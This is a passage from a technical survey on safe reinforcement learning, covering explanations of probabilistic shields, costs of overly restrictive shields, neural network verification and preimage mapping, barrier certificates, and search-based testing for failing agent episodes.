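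$$\mathrm{risk}(s,h)=\min_\pi \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(\text{violation within }h\text{ steps}),\qquad \mathrm{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1).$$

In the example with three bridges, taking bridge A has a risk of 0.10, bridge B 0.04 and bridge C 0.30. The risk of the starting state is 0.04, because the safest policy always takes bridge B. The policy that chose among the bridges at random had a risk of 0.122.

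Rieder and colleagues compare these action risks with a threshold $\varepsilon$ and sort the states into four classes:

| Class | Condition | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ | All actions |
| Critical | Some actions have a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, others exceed it | The actions with a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds $\varepsilon$, but no violation has happened yet | Only the least risky action |
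| Unsafe | The agent has already violated the requirement | Nothing |

With a threshold of 0.05, the robot's starting state is critical and the shield allows only B. At 0.3 the state is safe, and at 0.03 it is dangerous. Even in a dangerous state, the robot may take B, because otherwise it could not act at all. If the threshold is 0 and the horizon is infinite, the safe and critical states together form the feasible region.

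### From the state to the consequences of an action

One could turn the whole table into a single decision tree, as Brázdil and colleagues did for dangerous strategies. A shield is harder to compress because it often allows several actions in a state, and the tree must reproduce that exact set. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into several trees. In their example, a car at position 3 approaches an obstacle at position 7, and a user asks why the car may not keep its speed.

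The first tree sorts states into the four classes. Its tests compare features of the state with constants, and designers can add features, such as the distance to the obstacle. Here the tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 meters. The tree has to classify every state in the model correctly, so it is not an approximation.

Each leaf with critical or dangerous states has a second tree that shows which actions the shield allows in those states. The shield allows the car only to brake because the obstacle is less than 5 meters away. At a greater distance, the car could also keep its speed.

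If the user still doubts that keeping the speed is too risky, the method builds an execution tree, which shows what could happen next. It assumes a policy that takes the blocked action in the current state and the least risky action everywhere else. The k-shortest-path search used for counterexamples then finds enough paths to a violation that their combined probability exceeds the threshold. Paths that begin the same way share a branch. In the example, keeping the speed takes the car to position 5, where even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

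The tree already assumes the safest driving after the blocked action, so the car could not make the action acceptable by driving more carefully afterward. The tree shows only one continuation, so the user still has to trust the model checker's result that no safer one exists. Proving this would require an inequality for every alternative action, as in the certificates for conflicting requirements.

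The construction also has a small flaw, because the fixed policy repeats the blocked action whenever a path returns to the current state. The tree can therefore include violations that the safest behavior would have avoided. These paths are poor evidence for the shield's decision, though the decision is still correct because it relies on the risk computed earlier.

### Ice, highways and taxiways

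Rieder and colleagues tested the method on the icy grid of Frozen Lake, where the agent has to avoid holes and each move has a 0.05 probability of going in a different direction. In one state, the shield blocks a move north. The execution tree shows paths into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, which exceeds the threshold of 0.075 even if the agent takes only the safest actions afterward. The second tree for the dangerous states on this grid amounts to a short rule that the agent should move east if the holes in that direction are far enough away, and otherwise head for the nearest safe state.

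They also generated random grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield's table and took about two seconds to compute. The trees stayed small when holes covered about 4 percent of the grid but grew at 20 percent, because critical and dangerous states are harder to tell apart when several holes are close together.

In the highway task, a car has to stay at least 20 meters from other vehicles. In the taxiing task, an aircraft has to stay near the centerline without turning more than 20 degrees away from it. Both tasks use a threshold of 0. The last three columns give the number of nodes:

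| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Single tree | First tree | Second trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 | 6 and 5 |

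For the largest task, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the second trees. The reduction is large with either set of sizes. Most of it comes from replacing the table with a single tree, which is already about 400 times smaller.

### Are smaller trees easier to understand?

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. This measure may exaggerate the benefit of splitting the tree, because someone who asks about one state follows only a single path from the root to a leaf. If the trees were perfectly balanced, the 555-node tree would take about eight tests, while the 57-node tree and a 45-node tree would take nine or ten together. Real trees are rarely balanced, so a proper comparison would require measuring the actual paths. The small trees have a clearer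 advantage for someone who wants an overview of when the shield intervenes.

The averages also leave out large differences between trees and between tasks. In the two-lane task with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes, while the others are small. In the simplest task, a single seven-node tree already describes the whole shield, so splitting it only adds nodes.

Much of the trees' compactness depends on features that people supplied. For example, the distance that would remain after the car accelerates combines a calculation about future positions into a single test. The node count doesn't measure the effort of understanding that calculation. In the largest task, the trees grew because the car can sometimes escape a collision by moving to the rightmost lane and braking. Rieder and colleagues say that a feature for such cases would shrink the tree drastically but require more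 detailed domain knowledge. They plan to automate the search for features.

### What the guarantee covers

The explanations are only as accurate as the model. When Rieder and colleagues trained an agent on the three-lane highway with variable speed, a few crashes happened despite the shield because the model did not match the simulator exactly. The threshold was 0, so the shield must have allowed actions that carried no risk in the model but some in the simulator, and the trees would have described those actions as safe.

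An engineer without an accurate model can estimate one while the agent learns. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the known set of possible transitions and compute an interval for each transition's probability. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit is 0.2. A cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one it has too little data about. Trees built from a cautious shield would therefore give the same explanation for both. If the explanation included the interval, the user could see whether to avoid the action or collect more data about it.

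Even with an exact model, the threshold does not limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose a robot has to cross ten rivers, and at each one it can take either a safe detour or a bridge that collapses with probability 0.05. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows every bridge, because the robot could take the detour at every later river. A robot that takes all ten bridges falls with probability $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$.

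In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that managed a device's power supply and had a risk of 0.479. A shield that blocks an action only if it raises the risk by more than a fixed amount allowed every action the agent chose, although the limit was 0.01.

### How a shield can block the reward target

A shield may also block an action the agent needs to reach its reward target. In the example with two routes, a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the short route, which has a risk of 0.1, so the best return drops from 9 to 6. The safety limit causes half of this loss, since the best return within a risk limit of 0.05 is 7.5, and the shield causes the other half. A target of 7 is therefore achievable within the safety limit, but the agent cannot reach it under this shield, even with more training.

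An engineer with a complete model can measure the lost return by solving the Bellman equation twice, once over all actions and once over only the allowed ones. The linear program for conflicting requirements gives the best return within the safety limit, which lets the engineer separate the return lost to the limit from the return lost to the shield. The engineer can find the blocks that reduce return the most by allowing one blocked action at a time and computing the new return and risk. The explanation trees lack this information because the model behind them does not require rewards.

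Without a complete model, one has to compare agents trained with and without the shield. The comparison should include their risk, since an unshielded agent may earn more reward only by breaking the safety limit. The comparison also mixes two effects, because a shield changes both which policies are possible and how quickly the agent learns.

Shielding often improves learning. In the Frozen Lake experiments of Rieder and colleagues, the shielded agent learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one stayed near its starting position to avoid the holes. Jansen and colleagues report that agents in Pac-Man and a service-robot task needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes with a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent never learned to evade an opponent, so its reward stayed low.

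*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shield need not reduce the final return. The argument applies to requirements that the agent must never violate and a filter that changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest feasible region. If a learning algorithm finds the best policy under this filter, that policy earns as much as the best policy that is always safe. The researchers also trained a simulated car with a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. The car had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each, and its final return matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter.

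The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, not with the best policy overall. If the robot must never fall into the river, only the long route is safe, so the filter does not reduce the best return the robot can achieve. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a filter can reduce the return if its safe region is too small.

In a related result, *Follow the STARs* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, shielding an already trained policy keeps its discounted reward close to the original policy's. One assumption is that some policy can meet the requirement from every state, which is false for a car that can no longer avoid a wall.

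### The cost of too much caution

Brorholt and colleagues measured return and risk together in a task where an agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it:

| Shield | Return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Exact transition probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Cautious estimates, looking 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Cautious estimates, looking 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |

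The first drop in return came from avoiding crashes in almost every episode. Replacing the exact probabilities with cautious estimates lowered return by even more and prevented very few additional crashes. Part of that loss may come from training, because the agent had to adapt every time the shield changed. Looking 200 steps ahead removed most of the remaining return, although the risk was already below the shield's 5 percent threshold.

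Looking too few steps ahead has the opposite effect. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more profitable one whose risk appears later. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the profitable road, which gave a return of 9.57, but 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, the return was 5.12 and no episode was unsafe.

Heck and colleagues found that shields that allow only the safest actions are extremely restrictive. One of their agents crossed a slippery corridor with a risk of 0.125, well within the limit of 0.2, so it needed no shield. The strict shield still allowed only 2 percent of its choices. Heck and colleagues measured how many choices each shield allowed but not how much return the agent lost.

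They also prove that no method can always avoid unnecessary blocks if the limit is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless door and a deadly one, and the agent's probability of dying must be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly door in either room but not both meets this limit, while a policy that takes it in both always dies. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered. If it allows the deadly door in both rooms, it fails to stop the policy that always dies, and if it blocks the door in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

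Their alternative starts with the strict shield and adds choices from recorded episodes one at a time. It keeps a choice only if every policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the corridor, the resulting shield allowed 96.8 percent of the agent's choices. It can also account for how often a policy picks each action, so the river robot could take each route half the time and earn 7.5. *ProSh* (2025) instead tracks how much of a risk budget the agent has left.

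More permissive shields are harder to explain with trees based only on the state. In the two-room example, the shield allows the deadly door in whichever room comes first in the records. It blocks the same door in the other room because the first room has already used up the allowed risk. An execution tree that starts in the second room cannot show this reason.

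## For which inputs does the policy network choose an unsafe action?

A shield corrects a policy's choices but leaves the policy unchanged, so an engineer may also want to know when the network would choose an unsafe action on its own. With finitely many states, a program can check which action the network chooses in each one. If the network takes a distance or a speed as input, there are far too many possible values to check, so verification tools analyze its weights instead.

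The verification survey by Marzari and colleagues calls the simplest version of this problem step-wise verification. Given a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs, the policy violates the safety requirement if $f(x)\in Y$ for at least one $x$ in $X$. The set $X$ is often a small neighborhood around one state, to allow for sensor noise. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, so $Y$ contains the outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. Step-wise verification requires this description of the unsafe actions but no model of the environment.

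### Bounds for a small network

Suppose a car has to brake whenever a wall is at most 4 meters away. Its network reads the distance $d$ and computes

$$u(d)=\mathrm{relu}(d-1)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(d-2)-0.5,$$

which is the score for keeping speed minus the score for braking. The car keeps its speed only if $u>0$. Here $X$ is the range from 0 to 4, and $Y$ contains all positive values of $u$.

Interval arithmetic bounds the output for all these distances at once. The value $d-1$ lies between $-1$ and 3, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, $d-2$ lies between $-2$ and 2, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on $u$ is therefore $0-2\cdot 2-0.5=-4.5$, and the upper bound is $3-2\cdot 0-0.5=2.5$.

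These bounds are correct but loose, because the calculation treats the neurons as independent although both depend on $d$. For $u$ to reach 2.5, the first neuron would have to output 3 while the second outputs 0. The first outputs 3 only at $d=4$, where the second outputs 2. The true range of $u$ is from $-1.5$ to 0.5.

A check like this can end in three ways:

- **Violation:** The tool finds a concrete input with an unsafe output. At $d=2$, for example, $u=0.5$ and the car keeps its speed.
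- **Proof of safety:** The bounds do not overlap the unsafe set, so no input in $X$ can violate the requirement.
- **No answer:** The bounds overlap the unsafe set, but the tool has found no violating input.

Distances from 3 to 4 meters illustrate the last case. The bounds on $u$ are $-2.5$ and 0.5, which overlap the unsafe set even though the car brakes at every distance in this range. Splitting the range at 3.5 meters tightens the bounds to $-1.5$ and 0 for the lower half and to $-2$ and $-0.5$ for the upper half, so $u$ is never positive.

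*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) combines splitting with formulas that keep track of the inputs. Between 3 and 4 meters, both neurons receive positive values, so relu changes nothing and $u$ simplifies to $2.5-d$. This gives the exact range, $-1.5$ to $-0.5$, without splitting. If a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the paper's tool, ReluVal, uses plain numbers instead of a formula for that neuron. Within four hours, ReluVal proved a property that an older verifier, Reluplex, had not settled after five days.

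Reluplex encodes the network and the unsafe condition as logical constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Given enough time, an exact solver like this finds a violating input or proves that none exists. But the problem is NP-complete, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In the survey's benchmarks, tools based on bounds scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. Those benchmarks cover only sensor noise in fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions.

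For methods based on bounds, the survey counts a violation only if the whole set of computed outputs lies inside $Y$, which means that every input in $X$ leads to an unsafe action. For the car, the range from $-4.5$ to 2.5 is not entirely inside the unsafe set, so there is no violation under this definition, even though the car keeps its speed at 2 meters. The lack of a violation therefore doesn't mean that the policy is safe. To prove safety, the computed range must not overlap $Y$ at all.

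### Mapping the unsafe inputs

The violation at 2 meters could be an isolated glitch or part of a larger problem. The unsafe preimage settles this, because it contains every input in $X$ that leads to an unsafe output:

$$\Gamma=\{x\in X\mid f(x)\in Y\}.$$

For the car, $\Gamma$ contains the distances between 1.5 and 2.5 meters, a quarter of the range. An engineer now knows where the policy fails and can collect more training data there.

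*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) computes the size of this set by repeatedly splitting the input space. A verifier checks whether each region contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks. For the car, the algorithm ends with six intervals. The intervals from 1.5 to 2 and from 2 to 2.5 are unsafe, except at the boundary points where $u=0$.

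They prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. That is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists. In their tests, the exact algorithm took over three hours for small networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours for networks with five inputs.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, cuts the input region so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count the violations exactly. It then scales the count up to account for the discarded parts. CountingProVe runs this procedure 350 times, lowers each estimate slightly, and takes the smallest. A single run has up to a 98.6 percent chance of overestimating the true violation rate, but the chance that all 350 overestimate it is below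 1 percent, so the smallest estimate is a lower bound with more than 99 percent confidence. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

One test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and a requirement on how it ranks its advisories when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In four hours, CountingProVe placed the share of inputs that violate the requirement between 2.35 and 5.22 percent. The paper suggests treating this share as the probability of a violation, which is valid only if all inputs are equally likely. For example, the car's network chooses an unsafe action for 25 percent of inputs, but the car's risk depends on how often it gets within 2.5 meters of a wall.

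### Faster maps with gaps

A list of unsafe regions is more useful for repairs than the percentage of inputs that are unsafe, and an approximate list takes much less computation than an exact one. *PREMAP* (2024) replaces the network with linear bounds and splits the input space where those bounds are too loose. It can produce lists that contain only inputs that provably lead to the unsafe action. Other methods accept a small error. For example, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents ε-ProVe, which uses sampling to classify regions.

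*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, a method designed to produce shorter lists. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict which inputs give outputs in $Y$. The trees divide the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps a box only if about 1,380 samples from it all have outputs in $Y$, and it draws new samples if the box has too few. If more than 0.5 percent of a box gave outputs outside $Y$, the box would have less than a 0.001 probability of passing this test.

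That guarantee applies to each box separately. Among 1,000 candidate boxes that are all just below the required purity, one would pass on average.

The survey compares these methods using results from the RF-ProVe paper, which has the same first author. VCAS, another aircraft collision avoidance system, consists of nine small networks, each with four inputs and 21 hidden neurons, according to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). Dubin's rejoin is a larger aircraft-control task. The VCAS figures are averages over its networks:

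| Task | Method | Share of preimage found | Error | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 s |
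| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 s |

The exact method cannot handle networks as large as those used for Dubin's rejoin. Only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90 percent on that task, and its list is short enough for a person to inspect. Without the additional sampling, the error rose from 0.3 to 3.43 percent and the list grew to 308 boxes.

In these tests, what the survey calls the unsafe preimage is just the set of inputs for which particular outputs score highest. For VCAS, it is the set for which the first of nine advisories scores highest. The comparison therefore shows how quickly each method maps such a set, not whether these policies are dangerous.

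The error column also does not count the inputs that the methods missed. RF-ProVe's list for VCAS has almost no wrong entries but lacks 9.5 percent of the region. If the region were unsafe, a shield that blocked only the listed boxes would let the missing inputs through. A shield needs an over-approximation, a set that contains every unsafe input and perhaps some safe ones. For the car, the range from 1.25 to 2.75 meters would be such a set. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents PREMAP2, which can compute both under- and over-approximations.

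### Which readings force the action?

Verifiers can also explain a single decision. Suppose a robot's network takes the short route over the river if $2a+b+c>1.5$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if the goal is close, the battery is low and the ground is dry, respectively, and 0 otherwise. If all three are 1, the robot takes the short route, and it would do so whatever the battery and the ground were like, so "the goal is close" is a sufficient explanation.

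Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define an explanation of the action $N(v)$ for an input $v$ as a set $E$ of features such that

$$\text{for every input }x:\quad x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in E\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=N(v).$$

An explanation is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks this guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. The deletion filter for conflicting requirements also finds a minimal explanation when applied to features. If it tests $a$ first, it discards $a$, because $b$ and $c$ together still force the short route. It must then keep $b$ and $c$, which form a minimal explanation but not a minimum one, since $a$ alone is enough.

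One way to find a minimum explanation is to look for contrastive sets, which are sets of features whose change can lead to a different action. For the robot, the smallest are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive set, because otherwise changing all the features in that set could lead to a different action. The smallest set that includes a feature from both is $\{a\}$.

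Bassan and colleagues extend this to runs of several steps. If an input feature cannot change between steps, an explanation that fixes it at the first step doesn't need to mention it again. They tested this on agents moving through a grid, with eight input features per state and runs of up to 14 steps. Explaining each step separately required 35 features per run on average. A method that used the links between steps needed 7 and took 39 seconds on average. Both methods solved over 98 percent of the cases. Encoding all the steps as one large network solved fewer than a third within the time limit.

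The guarantee covers every combination of values for the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. This can make explanations longer than necessary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) allows the free features to vary only within a fixed distance of the original input, which weakens the guarantee but can shorten the explanation. It also saves time by starting from a simplified network and refining it. Computation is also slow because each attempt to remove a feature has to wait for the previous one. *FAME* (2026) avoids this fixed order. Both papers explain individual predictions, not the behavior of a policy over time.

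Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, address behavior over time, including runs that never end. In their example, a program controls two users' access to a resource, and once user 1 makes a request, user 2 never gets access. In a run where both users make requests at every step, user 1's first request is enough to explain why user 2 never gets access. Their method works on a finite transition system, so one would first have to convert a network and its environment into such a system. Even then, checking an explanation is PSPACE-complete, so it is believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

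### From one decision to a whole run

A violating input matters only if the policy can reach it. If the car always brakes at 4 meters and stops at 3, it never reaches the distances where its network fails. The survey notes that, similarly, a verifier checking a policy with memory may find a memory state that leads to an unsafe action but that no sequence of observations could produce.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If engineers fix the network so that it brakes at every distance up to 4 meters, it passes the check. But at 20 meters per second, braking at 4 meters is far too late, since the vehicle in the earlier braking example needed 20 meters.

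Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found this kind of gap in a widely used test case. Most researchers had checked single decisions, such as whether the system commands a turn when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead. Bak and Tran analyzed whole encounters by working backward from all possible collisions. They computed which states one second earlier could have led there, kept those in which the networks would issue the required command, and repeated the step. If this search reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, it has found a complete path to a collision.

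To keep the search finite, they rounded the states to a grid and ran the networks on the rounded values. They then refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original, unrounded system also led to a collision. These collisions occurred even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every command and another aircraft that flies straight.

Local checks can also make a system look less safe than it is. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) found thousands of inputs for which its networks gave unsafe advisories. But *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) proved that networks for a similar task are safe over whole encounters, as long as the aircraft's movements stay within certain bounds.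 Relaxing those bounds could lead to unsafe encounters.

Most multi-step methods work forward from the initial states. They bound the actions the network can choose, use a model of the environment to bound the next states, and repeat. The errors accumulate. Suppose a car starts 2 to 4 meters to the right of the road's center, and at each step its policy moves it halfway back. After four steps, it is at most 0.25 meters from the center. A calculation that bounds the position and the correction separately gives these results:

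| Step | True position (meters) | Computed bounds (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.5 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −3 to 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −4.875 to 5.25 |

If the edges of the road are 4.5 meters from the center, the analysis can no longer rule out an accident at the fourth step. Better methods track the link between position and correction, but according to the survey, their bounds also become more conservative over long runs.

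### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the run step by step. It is a function $B$ of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- $B(s)\le 0$ in every initial state.
- $B(s)>0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B(s)\le 0$, then $B(s')\le 0$ for the next state $s'$ under the policy.

Together, they prove that the policy never reaches an unsafe state. For the car on the road, $B(x)=|x|-4.5$ works, where $x$ is the distance to the right of the center. The car starts between the edges, and halving its distance from the center keeps it there. The certificate resembles the one for unsolvable planning tasks, which is a set of states that no action can leave. Here, only the policy's actions have to stay within the set.

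For complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to represent $B$. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which a learner proposes a policy and a certificate, and a verifier searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and tries again. The verifier has to check the certificate's network as well as the policy. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that this becomes difficult as the networks or the number of state variables grow.

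A policy can be safe even if the check fails. Suppose the learner proposes a certificate function that is negative or zero only between 2 and 4.5 meters to the right of the center. This range includes all the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones, but a car at 2 meters moves to 1 meter, which is outside the range. The verifier correctly rejects the certificate, although the car is moving toward safety.

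*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU certificate is valid, so a tool that checks this condition can prove a certificate invalid rather than only fail to confirm it. An invalid certificate doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because training can fail by chance. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) runs each experiment with ten random initializations and reports the share that ends with a valid certificate. If even one run succeeds, the system is safe, and the other runs failed because of training.

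*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) makes repairs in an order that helps to locate the problem. It first keeps the policy fixed and adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's network. If that works, the policy was already safe, as in the road example, where replacing the function with $|x|-4.5$ is enough. If it doesn't, the method adjusts the policy and the certificate's last layer together, and if necessary retrains both networks. A failure at the first stage doesn't prove that the policy is at fault, because a valid certificate might require changes to the certificate network's other layers.

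In principle, every safe policy has a certificate, because one can set $B$ to 0 in the states the policy can reach and to 1 everywhere else. A proof that no certificate exists would therefore show that the policy is unsafe, but a failed search covers only the functions that the chosen network can represent and the training can find. To prove that the policy is unsafe, an engineer needs a run that starts in an initial state and ends in an unsafe one. The state where a candidate certificate fails may be part of such a run. The engineer can check by simulating forward from that state to see whether the policy reaches an unsafe state, and searching backward to see whether the policy can get there from an initial state.

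## Which steps of an episode decide that it fails?

Engineers can simulate the policy from a suspicious state without its weights or a written model of the environment. If they have only a simulator, or only recorded episodes, they first need an episode that fails, and can then look for the step that decided the failure.

### Searching for failing episodes

The simplest way to search for failures is to run the policy from many random starting states. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool that uses earlier episodes to decide what to try next. STARLA looks only for what the paper calls functional faults, where the agent enters a state that violates a requirement, and not for reward faults, where the return of an episode stays below a threshold.

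The method starts with 1,500 episodes from random starting states and applies a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines, alters and selects episodes. It favors episodes with a low reward, a high predicted probability of a fault, or uncertain decisions. A decision is uncertain if the policy's two most likely actions have similar probabilities, so a slight disturbance can change which one it takes.

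The algorithm combines two episodes by joining the beginning of one to the end of the other, which makes sense only if both pass through similar states. For every action $a$ in a state $s$, STARLA divides the agent's estimate of future return, $Q(s,a)$, by a chosen width $d$ and rounds up. Two states count as the same abstract state if these rounded numbers agree for all actions. With $d=1$, estimates of 4.2 and 4.9 both round up to 5, while 5.1 rounds up to 6. The algorithm alters an episode by changing one state slightly and letting the agent continue from there.

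A joined episode may be impossible in the real environment, so STARLA reruns the final candidates in the simulator and keeps only those that fail. If the agent deviates from the candidate's actions during the rerun, STARLA shows the agent the candidate's state instead of the actual one. Some of the failures therefore occur only if the agent's sensors are slightly wrong.

A classifier predicts the probability of a fault using only which abstract states occur in an episode. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the classifier was 63 percent accurate with 195,073 abstract states, 97 percent with 1,035 and 77 percent with only four. Very narrow abstract states hardly ever recur, and very wide ones mix safe and dangerous situations.

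Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on two tasks. An episode was faulty if the cart left its track in Cart-Pole or the car crossed the left border of the valley in Mountain Car. With 5,441 runs in Cart-Pole, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes and random testing found an average of 1,789. With 2,948 runs in Mountain Car, the averages were 466 and 390. These run counts exclude the 1,500 initial episodes. Including them reduces STARLA's lead from 32 to 25 percent in Cart-Pole and from 19.5 to 11 percent in Mountain Car.

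The experiments do not show how well the search finds rare failures, because a third of the random runs in Cart-Pole and 13 percent of those in Mountain Car were faulty. If only one episode in 10,000 failed, there would be an 86 percent chance that 1,500 random runs contained no failure. The classifier would then have to learn about failures from the agent's training episodes, which STARLA also uses. But an agent explores during training, so some of those failures may involve behavior that the finished policy no longer has.

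### Rules that describe when the agent fails

After the search, Zolfagharian and colleagues train decision trees to distinguish faulty episodes from normal ones. Each path through a tree is a rule. One Cart-Pole rule predicts a fault if an episode contains abstract states 12 and 23 but not abstract state 5. To interpret this rule, they look at typical cart positions and pole angles in those states. In states 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right, so the agent can keep the pole up only by driving over the border. In state 5, the pole is nearly upright and the cart still has room to move.

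The median precision and recall of these rules were both about 99 percent in Cart-Pole, and 96 and 93 percent in Mountain Car. But the faulty episodes in this test came from STARLA and the normal ones from random runs, so a tree could score well partly by separating episodes by their source. Half of the test episodes were faulty, and precision would be lower if failures were rarer. If one episode in 1,000 failed, about 93 percent of the rule's alarms would be false at the error rates measured in Cart-Pole.

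The rule also describes a situation in which the agent has no good options left. Its mistake probably came earlier, when it let the pole lean that far so close to the border. Finding that mistake requires changing the agent's actions and comparing the results.

### One failure with two decisive steps

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 if it reaches a customer and 0 otherwise. It leaves the depot by the left door, drives past a charger, takes the hill road and turns left toward the customer, but its battery runs out before it arrives. Both doors lead to the same yard. At the charger, the robot could have charged or waited instead. The valley road needs less power, and at its end the customer is on the right.

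| Step | Recorded action | Replacement | Return if the other recorded actions stay the same | Return if the policy chooses the later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left door | Right door | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Drive past the charger | Charge | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Drive past the charger | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Hill road | Valley road | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | Turn left | Turn right | 0 | 0 |

Charging at step 2 restores the full return, while waiting there changes nothing. Replacing the action at random would therefore give an average return of 5. If the robot had nine useless alternatives at that step instead of one, the average would be 1, and the step would look unimportant even though charging there restores the full return.

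Whether step 3 decided the failure depends on how the robot's later actions are chosen. If the robot takes the valley road and then repeats its recorded left turn, it misses the customer. If the policy instead chooses the turn based on the robot's new location, the robot would turn right. Any claim that a step decided the failure therefore has to specify the replacement action and how later actions are chosen.

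### Comparing the policy with a baseline

Engineers can fix the later behavior by choosing a baseline policy, such as a simple handwritten rule. They let the policy under test act up to step $t$, hand control to the baseline $b$, and compute

$$H_t=\underbrace{\sum_{i<t}r_i}_{\text{reward before }s_t}+\underbrace{V^b(s_t)}_{\text{baseline's value from }s_t}.$$

At the start, $H_1$ is the baseline's value. After the last step, $H$ is the return that the tested policy earned. The changes in $H$ from step to step therefore add up to the difference between the two. A large drop marks a step where the tested policy did worse than the baseline would have.

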